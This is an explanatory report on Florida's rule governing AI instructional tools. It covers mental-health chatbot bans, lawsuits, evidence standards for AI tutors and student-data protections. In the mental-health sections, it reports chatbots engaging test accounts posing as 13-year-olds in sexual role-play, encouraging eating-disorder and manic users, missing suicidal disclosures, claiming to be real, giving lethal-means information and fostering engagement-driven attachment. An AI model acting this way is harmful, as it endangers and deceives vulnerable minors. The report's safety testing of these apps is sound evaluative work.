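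A CAIML summary based on Common Sense Media's surveys and assessments from 2025 and 2026 gives much higher numbers. It reports that 75% of teenagers use AI chatbots for companionship and emotional support, that a third choose AI companions over people for serious conversations, and that about a third find these chats at least as satisfying as talking with real-life friends. Much of the gap is probably because chatting with an invented character and asking for help with depression are different activities. The 75% figure is too broad to show how many teenagers depend on a chatbot.

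Evidence of benefit is limited and mostly concerns adults. According to Common Sense Media, analyses that pool many studies find small to moderate short-term improvements in adults' depressive symptoms, but these gains largely fade. The largest study of young people tested Alongside, a chatbot that schools provide to students in grades 4 to 12. Distress fell at first, but this improvement disappeared by three months, and the study found largely no effect on depression, anxiety or loneliness.

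In another comparison, people using ELIZA, a decades-old conversation program without AI, improved more than people using a purpose-built AI chatbot. Common Sense Media suggests that any benefit may come from the structure of the exercise. If so, a school could get much of that benefit without using generative AI or risking a violation of the ban.

The argument that chatbots harm students rests partly on how clinicians treat particular conditions. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder seek reassurance, which keeps the disorder going, so treatment involves withholding it. A chatbot that reassures such a student at any hour works against that treatment. Similarly, a teenager who complains to an AI instead of having a difficult conversation with a classmate is avoiding it, and avoidance sustains anxiety. This reasoning is plausible, but it does not show how often chatbots make students worse.

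Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab used test accounts to conduct over 3,100 exchanges about 13 conditions with five mental health apps, according to Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026). They looked for missed warning signs, bad advice and failures to direct users to professional care. Two of the apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores around the end of the testing, without notice to users.

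The remaining consumer app, Wysa, received the worst rating, "unacceptable." *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing* (Prothero, 2026) reported that it had played adult sexual games with test users presented as 13-year-olds and had matched the enthusiasm of users who showed signs of eating disorders or mania. Wysa's chief executive, Jo Aggarwal, objected that the researchers had tested a free app for adults and not the company's separate product for young people. That is a fair point about the youth product but a weaker defense of the free app, because Wysa's terms allow users from age 13.

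Common Sense Media (2025) also judged the general chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers' mental health support. It found that they had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but still consistently failed to recognize other conditions. Companies have since released newer models, so the result may not apply to current versions, but it shows why approving a chatbot for essays should not imply approving it for emotional support.

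### The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

The best-known Florida case involves Character.AI, an app where users talk with customizable characters. A 14-year-old Florida boy died by suicide in 2024 after prolonged use of the app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in federal court in Orlando that year. They agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app's design caused his death.

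Kentucky was the first state to sue the company, also in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Its attorney general cited the deaths of the Florida boy and a 13-year-old girl in Colorado, as LegalReader's *Kentucky Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI* (2026) reported. The complaint concerns humanlike characters, the same feature that Florida's rule restricts. It alleges that these characters encouraged delusions and harmful behavior, and that the company did not disclose that a chatbot might assure a child it was real, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would bar teenagers from talking to its chatbots.

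Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a lawsuit against OpenAI on June 1, 2026, in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* reports that he filed it in a state court, the 10th Judicial Circuit. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the state illustrates the danger to minors with the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

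Benzinga's *Florida takes OpenAI to court, claims ChatGPT endangers users* reports OpenAI's reply that it had built protections for minors into its products, including a tool that predicts a user's age, a more protective setting when the age is uncertain, and parental controls.

Florida alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" to keep users engaged and sell subscriptions, according to the Miami Herald's *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*. That description is close to the rule's third prohibition, which covers relationship-building features that encourage a student to continue. If the attorney general is right about the design, a Florida district that puts ChatGPT on student accounts could be breaking the state's rule.

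The district could point out that the complaint is an allegation, that a version for schools may behave differently from the consumer product, and that administrators can restrict some features. But under the rule it is enough that a tool is "designed" to behave in a prohibited way, whatever settings a school chooses. Before approving any general chatbot, a district should get the vendor's written account of how the school version differs.

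All of these suits concern products that people obtained for themselves, which the school rule does not cover. They support keeping such designs out of schools, but they offer little evidence about a tool that a school supervises.

### The case for supervised support tools

The ban excludes the kind of mental health product that did best in testing. In the May 2026 assessment, Common Sense Media rated two school-based services far safer than Wysa. It rated Alongside, which has over 100,000 students in 19 states, "low" risk and Sonar, which has over 25,000 young people in nine states, "minimal" risk. When researchers simulated crises in both, a real person called the test account's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure.

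Alongside's students talk to a chatbot, which alerts counselors and administrators about high-risk topics, while Sonar's students text with human coaches, and AI suggests replies and flags concerns. Alongside shuts off the chat if a student sends more than 60 messages in under three hours, according to Prothero, so it is not built to maximize time on the app. KQED's *Should AI chatbots help students with their mental health* reported that Alongside's original chatbot, Kiwi, also prompts students to do a skill-building exercise at the end of a conversation.

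Alongside almost certainly falls under Florida's ban, since its purpose is to help with students' emotional problems. Sonar's status is less clear. Its coaches provide the relationship with students, but the ban on "any form" of AI designed to meet emotional needs could include software that drafts a coach's messages. A district that wanted to be sure of complying would need a version of Sonar without the AI.

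Supporters of supervised tools point to the shortage of school counselors and psychologists. In *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care*, MacPhee and Sgaier acknowledge that generative AI has given young people instructions on lethal means of suicide and advice on hiding symptoms from adults. But because young people already use AI, the two argue for asking when it could lead them to human care. Florida's rule bars schools from offering a chatbot that alerts a counselor, though students can still use consumer chatbots at home.

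Supervision has limits too. During the tests, Alongside marked at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts as "Risk Level: None," so a counselor reading the dashboard could easily have missed it. It also struggled to flag eating disorders, though the company says it has since improved this. Sonar's coaches might come to approve AI suggestions without enough thought. Common Sense Media's institute gets some of its funding from makers of technologies it evaluates, though it says companies have no influence on its scores.

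The low ratings are for risk, and Alongside's three-month results give little reason to expect lasting benefit. A school that loses access to it may therefore miss the treatment less than the chance for an adult at school to learn early about something a student told the chatbot. The State Board could have preserved that chance with an exception for tools that quickly bring in a trained person. Without one, a Florida district that wants to give students more emotional support has to do so through people or through software without AI.

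## Judging whether a tool is suitable and helps students learn

An AI instructional tool that the companion ban does not exclude still needs approval. The school rule lists qualities that every approved tool must have and separately requires districts to review whether their tools help students learn. Officially adopted instructional materials are not exempt from these checks. The Florida Department of Education text defines almost none of the qualities, so each district will have to devise its own tests.

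### Young children and state standards

A reviewer can start with the grade level, because tools for prekindergarten through grade 5 need "additional review." Reviewers must check that the content suits the children's age and development, complies with Florida law and matches the state's academic standards. Every tool has to match the standards anyway, so the extra review mainly adds a judgment about age. The rule does not specify who makes that judgment or how. A district could have an early-childhood teacher try the product at the reading level of its youngest users and record what happens when a child types something frightening or clicks at random out of boredom.

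Chris Agnew of Stanford University said in Getting Down to Facts' *Q&A* that there is very little research on AI in early childhood. Stanford's November 2026 research review added five American school studies of student tools, none of which involved children below grade 5. Langreo (2026) reported in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* that AI's effects can differ with a child's age and the skill being learned. Good results with eighth graders may therefore not carry over to second graders.

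Matching a chatbot to state standards is harder than matching a textbook because the chatbot writes new text for each student, and reviewers can only read a sample. A vendor's chart linking activities to Florida's standards is a reasonable start. Teachers could then read perhaps twenty trial conversations per grade to see whether the chatbot uses methods that students of that age have learned, rather than, for example, answering a fourth grader's question about long division with algebra.

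The rule also requires tools to comply with Florida's "instructional materials framework," but does not define or cite it. This requirement applies to the tool itself, and a general chatbot has no curriculum of its own, although a district could argue that the chatbot complies if the teacher's assignments follow the framework.

### Accuracy and transparency

Districts must ensure that tools "are accurate," and the rule makes no allowance for occasional mistakes. No generative AI product could meet that requirement if it were read literally, so a district needs to choose an error rate it will accept. Other state law offers only partial guidance. Section 1003.42, which the Florida Senate reproduced in SB 1194, calls for materials that meet the highest standards of "historical accuracy," but it doesn't set a numerical threshold either.

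Some of the most encouraging experiments had a person checking the AI's work. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested 274 people on four areas of mathematics. Those who received ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, compared with less than 2% for those who received none. But Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that a human had to approve each of the AI's suggestions.

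*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 students at five UK schools, in which human tutors also vetted the messages. Students who received messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's teaching model, later did 5.5 percentage points better on new topics than students whose tutors wrote their own. The plausible range ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so the AI may not have helped. A vendor whose chatbot talks to children unsupervised cannot use either experiment as proof of accuracy.

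A district can run its own test. Teachers might write 100 questions, many containing typical student mistakes, and count how often the tutor gives a wrong answer, accepts wrong work or rejects correct work. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so in middle-school mathematics, misdiagnosing a student's mistake is probably a bigger risk than getting the arithmetic wrong. Even if the tutor made no errors on the 100 questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The rule also lets districts read student conversations to monitor accuracy, so they can keep checking a tool after approving it.

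"Transparent" has no definition either. At a minimum, students should know that they are talking to a machine. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that the UK platform presented its tutor to students as human, so a Florida district that copied the design exactly would have trouble calling it transparent. Districts could also require the vendor to name the underlying model and give notice before changing it, since a new model can invalidate earlier tests of the tool.

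### Viewpoint neutrality and disability access

"Viewpoint neutral" is a phrase from free speech law, where it means the government may not favor one opinion over another on the same subject. What it requires of a chatbot is less clear. A tool could decline all political questions, present the main positions on each, or help students argue any side they choose. Each approach is neutral in some sense, but the three would produce very different civics lessons.

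Neutrality can also conflict with accuracy. A history tutor that treated Holocaust denial as one of two respectable views would be neutral but inaccurate. The sensible reading applies neutrality to disputes over values and policy, and accuracy to established facts. Districts should write that distinction into their policies, though people will still disagree about how to classify some questions.

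The extent of any political lean in the AI products now sold to schools is unconfirmed. The learning experiments measured things like mathematics scores and essay quality, not political lean. Reviewers could test a product with paired requests, such as the best case for and against school vouchers, and compare the length, strength and number of caveats in the two answers. They should repeat each request because the same chatbot can answer differently each time. Raters with different politics should score the answers without seeing one another's marks, though the rule gives no passing score. The test has to use the school version, since a vendor's hidden instructions can change how the underlying model handles politics.

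Disability access is easier to check because the rule ties it to existing state and federal requirements. A vendor can report how its product meets accessibility standards, and students or staff who use screen readers, captions or keyboard controls can test the product. The rule also covers educators, so a teacher's dashboard has to be as accessible as the student's screen.

The rule may prohibit some features that improve access. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a mathematics tutor that seemed to reach some students with disabilities and English learners in Arizona. Jing Liu, the University of Maryland researcher who studied it, suspected this was because students could talk to a cartoon avatar of their own teacher. "It made the students want to use it," he said. Such an avatar could fall under the companion ban, so a district would need to find out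 whether the voice feature works without the avatar.

### Discrimination and the teacher's judgment

Section 1000.05 of the Florida Statutes prohibits discrimination in public education on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, disability, religion or marital status. To check whether a tool discriminates, reviewers could submit the same essay under different students' names, or the same answer in different dialects, and compare the feedback. If the tool accepts spoken input, they should also compare how well it recognizes speech in different accents.

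Since 2022 the same section has also treated promoting certain ideas in class as discrimination, such as the idea that people bear guilt for what others of their race did in the past. Teachers may discuss these ideas objectively but may not endorse them. If a student asks a chatbot for a persuasive essay defending one of them, one parent could call writing it endorsement, and another could say that refusing is not viewpoint neutral. The school rule requires compliance with both standards but does not explain how to reconcile them. A district could have the tool explain the idea and the objections to it, and leave persuasive essays on such subjects to the teacher.

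The rule also limits AI tools to "supplementing, and not replacing" teachers' professional judgment. It leaves unclear whether software replaces that judgment when it grades a quiz or moves a child to easier work. A practical test is whether the teacher can see the decision, understand it and reverse it. In Arizona, teachers chose which problems Goblins gave each student. The National Student Support Accelerator's *Research on AI Tutoring* advises schools to prioritize AI that supports human tutors over AI that replaces them.

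Some of the best evidence for protecting teachers' judgment comes from a teachers-only tool, which the rule would not cover. In an experiment in Turkey with 193 teachers and 2,816 students, some teachers received a chatbot for planning lessons and other work. According to the Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, they mostly used it to generate teaching materials, which they barely revised. Their students became less motivated, and test scores fell among students of the weaker teachers. A district concerned about this effect would need a separate policy.

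### What vendors must disclose about effectiveness

Before approving a tool, a district must require the vendor to disclose the tool's known instructional limitations and any available independent studies of whether it works. The district must also review the evidence to decide whether "continued use" supports learning, which implies another review after students have started using the tool. The rule doesn't set a date for that review or a minimum learning gain, and it doesn't explicitly require districts to drop a tool that fails.

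A lack of studies "may not, by itself, preclude approval," so a district cannot require every product to have a randomized trial. It can still refuse a product that has no studies and also makes too many mistakes.

There is a good argument for this clause, since a new product cannot have a long record and nobody can study a tool in schools if no school may use it. But the clause weakens a vendor's incentive to pay for a study that might turn out badly, and parents who see a tool on the district's public list may assume that someone has shown it works.

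The disclosure duty also has a gap. It covers independent evaluations, so a company whose own trial had disappointing results might not think it had to disclose them, unless they counted as a "known" limitation. Districts can close the gap by asking for every study of the product, published or not.

### The four ESSA evidence tiers

The rule gives "ESSA studies" as an example of suitable evidence. ESSA, the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, is the main federal law on elementary and secondary schools. Its top three tiers of evidence require a "statistically significant effect on improving student outcomes or other relevant outcomes," according to the statutory text quoted in the Kennedy Krieger Institute's *Unpacking Evidence-Based Practices*. An effect is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

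| Tier | Kind of study | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strong | Experiment, normally with random assignment | At least 350 participants, in more than one school or district |
| 2, moderate | Quasi-experiment, which compares similar groups without random assignment | The same |
| 3, promising | Correlational study, such as a comparison of heavier and lighter users | Statistical controls for differences between the groups |
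| 4, demonstrates a rationale | No study of the tool's effects yet | A research-based explanation of why it should work, and a study planned or underway |

The Kentucky Department of Education lists the size and site conditions and refers to federal guidance. American Institutes for Research's *Every Student Succeeds Act Evidence Requirements Across Federal Programs* (2019) adds the condition that the favorable result must not be overridden by negative results from other causal studies.

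Florida's rule does not require any particular tier of evidence, but federal funding rules may. Programs paid for with federal school improvement funds need evidence from Tiers 1 to 3, according to the California Department of Education. A Florida district that used those funds to buy an AI tutor that no study has tested could meet the state rule and still break the federal one.

A tier reflects the quality of the evidence, not how much students learned. A tiny gain in a large, careful experiment can earn Tier 1. Ratings can also become outdated. Evidence for ESSA (2026), a website that rates school programs, has revised its standards and re-reviews earlier ratings under the new ones, so a reviewer should check the date on a vendor's badge.

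### What a reviewer would find in the research

Stanford's repository held 1,686 papers on AI in education at the end of June 2026, of which 52 met Walker and colleagues' standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers they considered for the latest update, 201 were randomized trials or quasi-experiments, and 32 of those met the standard. An experiment cited by a vendor is therefore not, by itself, strong evidence that a tool works. Most papers in the repository have not been peer reviewed, and a language model did much of the first screening, so the review may have missed some good studies.

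Walker and colleagues concluded that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when it produces work for them, although neither use consistently improves learning. They found no evidence yet on whether gains last long term. In January, the economist David Deming had found only a few good studies, which showed clear harm from AI without guardrails. By November, he had read more than 75 studies, most of them randomized trials, and saw "some cause for optimism" (Deming, 2026, *The education of an AI skeptic*).

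The best-known warning is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The study involved nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. During four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some students practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, others used a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld answers, and a third group had no AI.

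Practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the tutoring version. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had one. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm but produced no clear gain over having no AI. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise the 127% improvement for a product that had not clearly helped students learn more. Asking students would not have revealed the problem, because those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

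But withholding answers is not a reliable sign of quality. In a later experiment that Walker and colleagues reviewed, 199 American college students learned more from immediate answers with explanations than from a chatbot that began with encouragement and hints.

Researchers usually report gains in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out scores are. A gain of 0.1 would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. One-on-one human tutoring produces an average gain of about 0.3.

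Oreopoulos and Low tested the product closest to what a Florida district might buy. They studied Khan Academy's practice software with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. They randomly chose grades within each school to use it during daily remedial mathematics sessions, while the other grades continued with their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and other software. The program raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year and cost about $15 per student.

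The AI may have contributed little to the gains, which were about what earlier research on Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor would predict. The typical student sent Khanmigo a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. On its face, the trial could support a Tier 1 rating for the whole package of software, AI and scheduled practice, but it cannot support one for the chatbot alone.

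Khan Academy's account of the same trial shows why reviewers should read the study itself. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, founder Sal Khan chose to "anchor on" a gain of 0.14, which he accurately described as the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. But that is about twice the average gain among all students assigned to the program, many of whom left the remedial sessions as their scores improved.

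Oreopoulos and colleagues tested the AI component more directly, in the same district in March 2026. They randomly assigned over 6,000 middle schoolers to use the practice platform NUMI with or without an AI tutor. Some students also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. A week later, the AI tutor had not improved scores overall. Among students who had to get three in a row right, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on one type of question they had practiced, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The tutor helped students recover from mistakes during practice but slowed them down, so they attempted fewer questions.

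| Trial | Students | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, Turkey | Nearly 1,000 in high school | No AI | Exam grades 17% lower with ordinary chatbot; no clear gain with tutoring version |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | 18 middle schools; 6,902 results, with students counted once per term | Usual remedial teaching | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations higher over a year |
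| Oreopoulos and colleagues, Tennessee | Over 6,000 in middle school | Same platform without AI | No overall gain after a week |
| Walker and colleagues, on a Google trial in Sierra Leone | 1,423 in grades 7 and 8 | Standard instruction | 0.26 higher after eight weeks |
| Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* | 211 American undergraduates | Other study resources | 0.28 higher at once, 0.21 after a week |

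The two largest gains come from settings unlike an ordinary Florida classroom. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the objectives, pairs of students worked with Google's Gemini, and the class then discussed the material. Contractor and Reyes gave undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Those who had ChatGPT draft the essay submitted better work, but that advantage was gone when they wrote without AI a week later. Students chose how to use ChatGPT, so this last finding is only suggestive.

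Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 University of Maryland professors to add an AI assistant to their courses. Barshay reported that the assistant reduced students' engagement and hurt their grades.

### Grading one tutor's evidence

Suppose a company asks a Florida district to approve "Osprey Math," a fictional AI tutor, for grades 4 to 6. It submits two studies:

- A company report covers 5,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in two districts. The 9% who used the tutor for at least 30 minutes a week scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than lighter users with similar earlier scores.
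- A university trial randomly assigned 240 seventh graders at one school to use the tutor or not for six weeks. The tutor's users scored 0.25 higher on a test that the company had written, and they could consult the tutor during it.

The company also discloses that the tutor sometimes misreads handwritten fractions.

The trial looks stronger because it used random assignment, but it has too few students and schools for Tier 1. A worse problem is that students could consult the tutor during the test, as students in Bastani's study could during practice, so the 0.25 result might reflect the tutor's knowledge of mathematics rather than their own. A reviewer should give this trial almost no weight as evidence of learning.

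Osprey's report might qualify for Tier 3, since it adjusts for earlier scores. But students who choose to practice every week are probably more motivated, and earlier scores only partly account for that. Liu's study of Goblins had the same weakness. Among 6,000 middle schoolers, those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 higher than similar students who used it less or not at all, but Barshay cautioned that this could not prove the tutor was the cause. Osprey's report is also not independent, and it leaves out what happened to the other 91% of students. Low use is common. LA School Report described an AI tutoring program whose students averaged two to five minutes a week instead of the two 30-minute sessions schools expected.

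The tutor's evidence for grade 6 fairly rates as a weak Tier 3. It has no evidence for grades 4 and 5, and would reach Tier 4 there only if the company had a sound rationale and a study planned or underway. Fractions are central to mathematics in those grades, so the handwriting problem matters more there than it would in grade 8. The district could reasonably decline the tutor for grades 4 and 5 because of both the missing studies and the handwriting problem. It could approve a one-year trial for grade 6 if the tutor passed the other checks.

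To make the trial a fair comparison, the district could draw lots among the students whose parents agreed to the tutor to decide who starts in August and who starts in January. Until January, the late starters would use the non-AI alternative that the rule already requires. In December, both groups would take the same test without AI. Comparing these students with those whose parents did not agree would repeat the company's mistake, since the families may differ in other ways.

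Most districts could not detect a realistic gain this way. If earlier scores explain about two-thirds of the differences in December scores, a comparison of 400 students would reliably detect only gains of about 0.17 standard deviations or more. That is more than twice the gain Oreopoulos and Low found over a full year. Detecting a gain of 0.07 would take around 2,300 students, so smaller districts would need to pool their results. A single district could still learn how many students used the tutor, how often it made mistakes and whether it did serious harm. If most of the sixth graders had stopped using Osprey by December, the district would have a good reason not to renew it, whatever the test scores showed.

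## Protecting student data, keeping records and reporting to the state

A district that approves a tutor like the fictional Osprey Math for grade 6 still needs a contract with the company. The school rule binds school boards, not vendors, so the board has to write most of the rule's limits on student data into that contract. District staff must also let parents see their children's conversations, publish a list of approved tools and report to the state.

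### What vendors may do with student data

Under the Florida Department of Education text, an approved tool may not "sell, monetize, profile, or commercially exploit student data to train commercial AI models." If "to train commercial AI models" applies to all four verbs, a vendor could sell data to an advertiser without breaking this clause, because the advertiser would not be training a model. A contract can avoid the problem by separately banning the sale of student data, advertising based on it, profiling beyond what teaching requires, and using it to train any model that the company sells to others. Osprey is a commercial product, so the ban on training should stop the company from using one district's conversations to improve the tutor it sells to the next.

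Older laws already protect some student data. Florida's main privacy law for school software is section 1006.1494, the Florida Statutes' *Student online personal information protection* (2024). The State Board's companion rule is 6A-1.09550, the Florida Department of Education's *Student Online Personal Information Protection*. Among federal laws, FERPA covers education records, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers data that online services collect from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, tightened the requirements in its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), and companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the changes.

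| Law | Whom it binds | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1006.1494 | Companies whose products are mainly for schools | Targeted advertising, sale, profiling for non-school purposes, unnecessary collection | General-audience products; data that no longer identifies a student |
| Rule 6A-1.09550 | District and charter boards | Online services that students must use, and contracts with vendors | Optional services; commercial sharing if parents can refuse it |
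| FERPA | Schools that receive federal education money | Disclosure of education records | Specific security measures |
| COPPA | Online services for children under 13, or that knowingly collect their data | Collection without a parent's consent; indefinite storage | Students aged 13 and over |

The largest gap is in the coverage of general chatbots. Section 1006.1494 does not apply to general-audience services, even if students log in with school credentials, so a district that put an ordinary consumer chatbot on student accounts would depend almost entirely on its contract to protect student data. The law probably does cover a version that the company designed and marketed for schools.

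The school rule also leaves a gap for data without names. Section 1006.1494 lets companies use information that is "not associated with an identified student" to improve educational products. The school rule has no such exception, but it doesn't define "student data," so a vendor could argue that a conversation is no longer student data once the student's name is removed. Clarke (2026) describes a similar "de-identification loophole" in FERPA.

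Removing a sixth grader's name from her conversations with an AI tutor does little to hide who she is if she has mentioned her street, her soccer team and her brother's surgery. Rule 6A-1.09550 treats information as personally identifiable if a reasonable person in the school community could use it to work out who the student is. The safest contract bans training on student conversations, even with names removed. Section 1006.1494 does not prohibit that use, but it does not entitle the vendor to the data either.

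The school rule is also stricter about consent. Under COPPA, a company may disclose a child's data to a third party for AI training if a parent separately agrees. The Federal Trade Commission decided that such training is never "integral" to a service, so the company can't include it in the general consent. Florida's ban has no consent exception, and it also applies to a company that uses the data to train its own model without disclosing it to anyone.

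The full review in rule 6A-1.09550, which includes a check of the vendor's terms of service and privacy policy, may not technically cover AI tools that need a parent's opt-in. It applies to services that students "are required to use," and a tool that needs an opt-in is arguably never required. But the school rule says AI tools must go through that review, so the board probably meant it to apply anyway, and districts should assume that it does.

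Parents cannot sue under section 1006.1494, since only the attorney general's Department of Legal Affairs can enforce it. This is another reason for a district to put the limits in the contract, so that it can cancel, demand deletion and recover its costs without waiting for the attorney general.

### Monitoring, scoring and profiling

AI instructional tools may not subject students to "undisclosed behavior monitoring, social scoring, or psychological profiling." The rule defines none of these terms, and "undisclosed" may apply to all three or only to the monitoring. If it applies to all three, a tool could build psychological profiles as long as the district told people about it. It would be strange for the board to allow that, so a district should treat scoring and profiling as forbidden and monitoring as allowed only if disclosed.

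An AI tutor has to keep track of what a student knows, and Section 1006.1494 expressly allows companies to use student data for adaptive learning. A tutor should therefore be able to estimate that a child has mastered adding fractions but not dividing them, though not that she is anxious or lazy. VKTR, a trade publication, lists features that fall between these cases, such as inferring confusion or effort, or rating a student's honesty.

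The vendor should have to list every inference its product makes about a student, who can see each one and whether the district can turn it off. The list should include safety alerts. If Osprey notifies a counselor when a student mentions suicide, it is monitoring behavior, probably for a good reason, and the district has to disclose that monitoring.

### The 30-day log

Tools must keep records of student interactions for at least 30 days so that parents can see them. The July draft set no period. The failed Senate bill required no transcripts, and neither did Senator Grall's stricter amendment to it, the Florida Senate's *Senator Amendment Bill No. CS for SB 482* (2026), which would have banned these tools before grade 6 and required opt-in after that. The 30-day minimum therefore appears to be the department's own addition.

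The rule does not specify whether a "record" is the full conversation or only a note that one took place, but the clause works only if it is the full conversation. Districts may also use the records to check a tool's accuracy and feedback, which they could not do with a list of login times.

The clause assumes that chat logs are education records under FERPA, but federal law does not clearly settle this. An education record must directly relate to a student, and the school or someone acting for it must maintain it. A log tied to a student's account easily meets the first condition. The dispute is over whether the log is "maintained." In written testimony to a US House committee, Venzke contrasted the traditional idea of records in "a filing cabinet in a records room" with a broader definition that covers records in any medium. The filing cabinet image comes from *Owasso v. Falvo*, a 2002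 Supreme Court decision which held that papers students grade for one another are not education records at that stage.

A vendor could compare a log that is deleted after a month to those papers. AACRAO, an association of college registrars, listed chatbot logs among the discussion questions for its webinar *Artificial Intelligence and FERPA*, so professionals evidently consider the matter unsettled.

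For Florida schools, the better interpretation is that the logs count as maintained records. According to VKTR's comparison of AI products, a tutor that retains nothing leaves no maintained record, while continuous logging creates one. Florida requires this logging, which the vendor does on the school's behalf. The State Board cannot change what the federal statute means, but its logging requirement changes the facts to which the statute applies.

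If the logs are education records, parents can also challenge inaccurate entries, and these rights pass to the student at 18. Staff must remove information about other students before showing a log to a parent. Florida also exempts education records from its public records law, so a log that is not an education record might be open to anyone who asked for it.

The 30-day minimum for keeping conversations can run out before a district answers a parent's request for records. The Florida Department of Education's rule 6A-1.0955, *Education Records*, gives the district up to 30 days to respond. If a parent asks 20 days after a conversation, the district can reply on day 50, when a vendor following the minimum would already have deleted it. FERPA's regulations forbid schools to destroy records while a request is outstanding, so the contract needs to provide for a "hold," an instruction that suspends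 deletion for one student.

### How long is too long

Thirty days is a minimum. For children under 13, eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*, the current COPPA text, bars indefinite storage and requires a written policy with a timeframe for deletion. Once the district gives notice, Section 1006.1494 requires deletion when the course ends, and no later than 90 days after a student leaves the district. A vendor could comply with these rules and still keep a year of a child's conversations.

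The PowerSchool breach is the best argument against letting that happen. PowerSchool stores student records for school systems in the United States and Canada. Global News reported that in December 2024 a hacker used compromised credentials to copy personal data from the company's student information system. The attack affected about 5.2 million Canadians, according to the Canadian broadcaster CHCH. PowerSchool paid a ransom, but the attacker also demanded money from school boards.

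Many of the victims had left school long before the breach, which reached "far beyond the current generation" of students, teachers and parents, according to Newfoundland and Labrador's *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001* (2026). A company that deletes old records prevents hackers from stealing them later.

The PowerSchool breach involved administrative records rather than tutoring conversations, so it is indirect evidence about AI tools. But a child may tell a chatbot things that schools don't collect on forms. Breaches have continued. *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach* (Blume, Khouri and Kaleem, 2026) reported a theft in October from ETS, the company that manages California's state tests. The next month, *Frontline Education Data Breach Impacts Over 1.3 Million* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers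 had used a flaw in third-party software to steal data on students and school staff.

Parents have a reasonable argument for keeping logs longer. A mother who sees a bad grade after nine weeks might want to know whether the tutor had been doing her son's homework since the start of the term, but a 30-day schedule would have deleted the early conversations. The best compromise is probably read-only access for parents, which the Senate bill offered as one option. Parents could read conversations as they happen, and the vendor would not need to store them for a year. Students should know that their parents and school staff can read what they type.

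The rule tells districts to "prioritize" vendors that store and process data in the United States, but districts may still choose vendors that do so elsewhere. A district could give domestic vendors extra points in its bidding process, and should ask where the AI model runs as well as where the files are stored. Keeping data in the country doesn't protect it from attackers who are also there. The man who went to prison for the PowerSchool extortion was a student in Massachusetts. *In which NYC Department of Education proves once again* (Haimson, 2026) reports that plaintiffs suing over the breach blame offshore security contractors. If they are right, districts should worry more about who can log in than about where the servers are.

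Contracts should cover subcontractors, staff access, security audits and prompt notice of a breach. Canadian investigators found that school boards had left some privacy and security terms out of their PowerSchool contracts and lacked policies for checking the company's safeguards, CHCH reported.

### The public list and the report to the state

Each district or charter board must publish a list of approved AI instructional tools, update it "regularly" and make it and the board's AI policies easy for parents to find. The school rule does not specify what each entry must contain. For required services, Rule 6A-1.09550 supplies much of that detail by requiring a website notice, which can go on the same page as the list. The notice must explain what personal information the service may collect, how the company will use it, when the company will destroy it and who else may receive it. It must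 also link to the terms of service and privacy policy if they are public.

The report to the Florida Department of Education covers tools that schools use, while the public list covers tools that they have approved. An approved tool that nobody uses would appear only on the list, and a tool that a school adopted without approval would still belong in the report.

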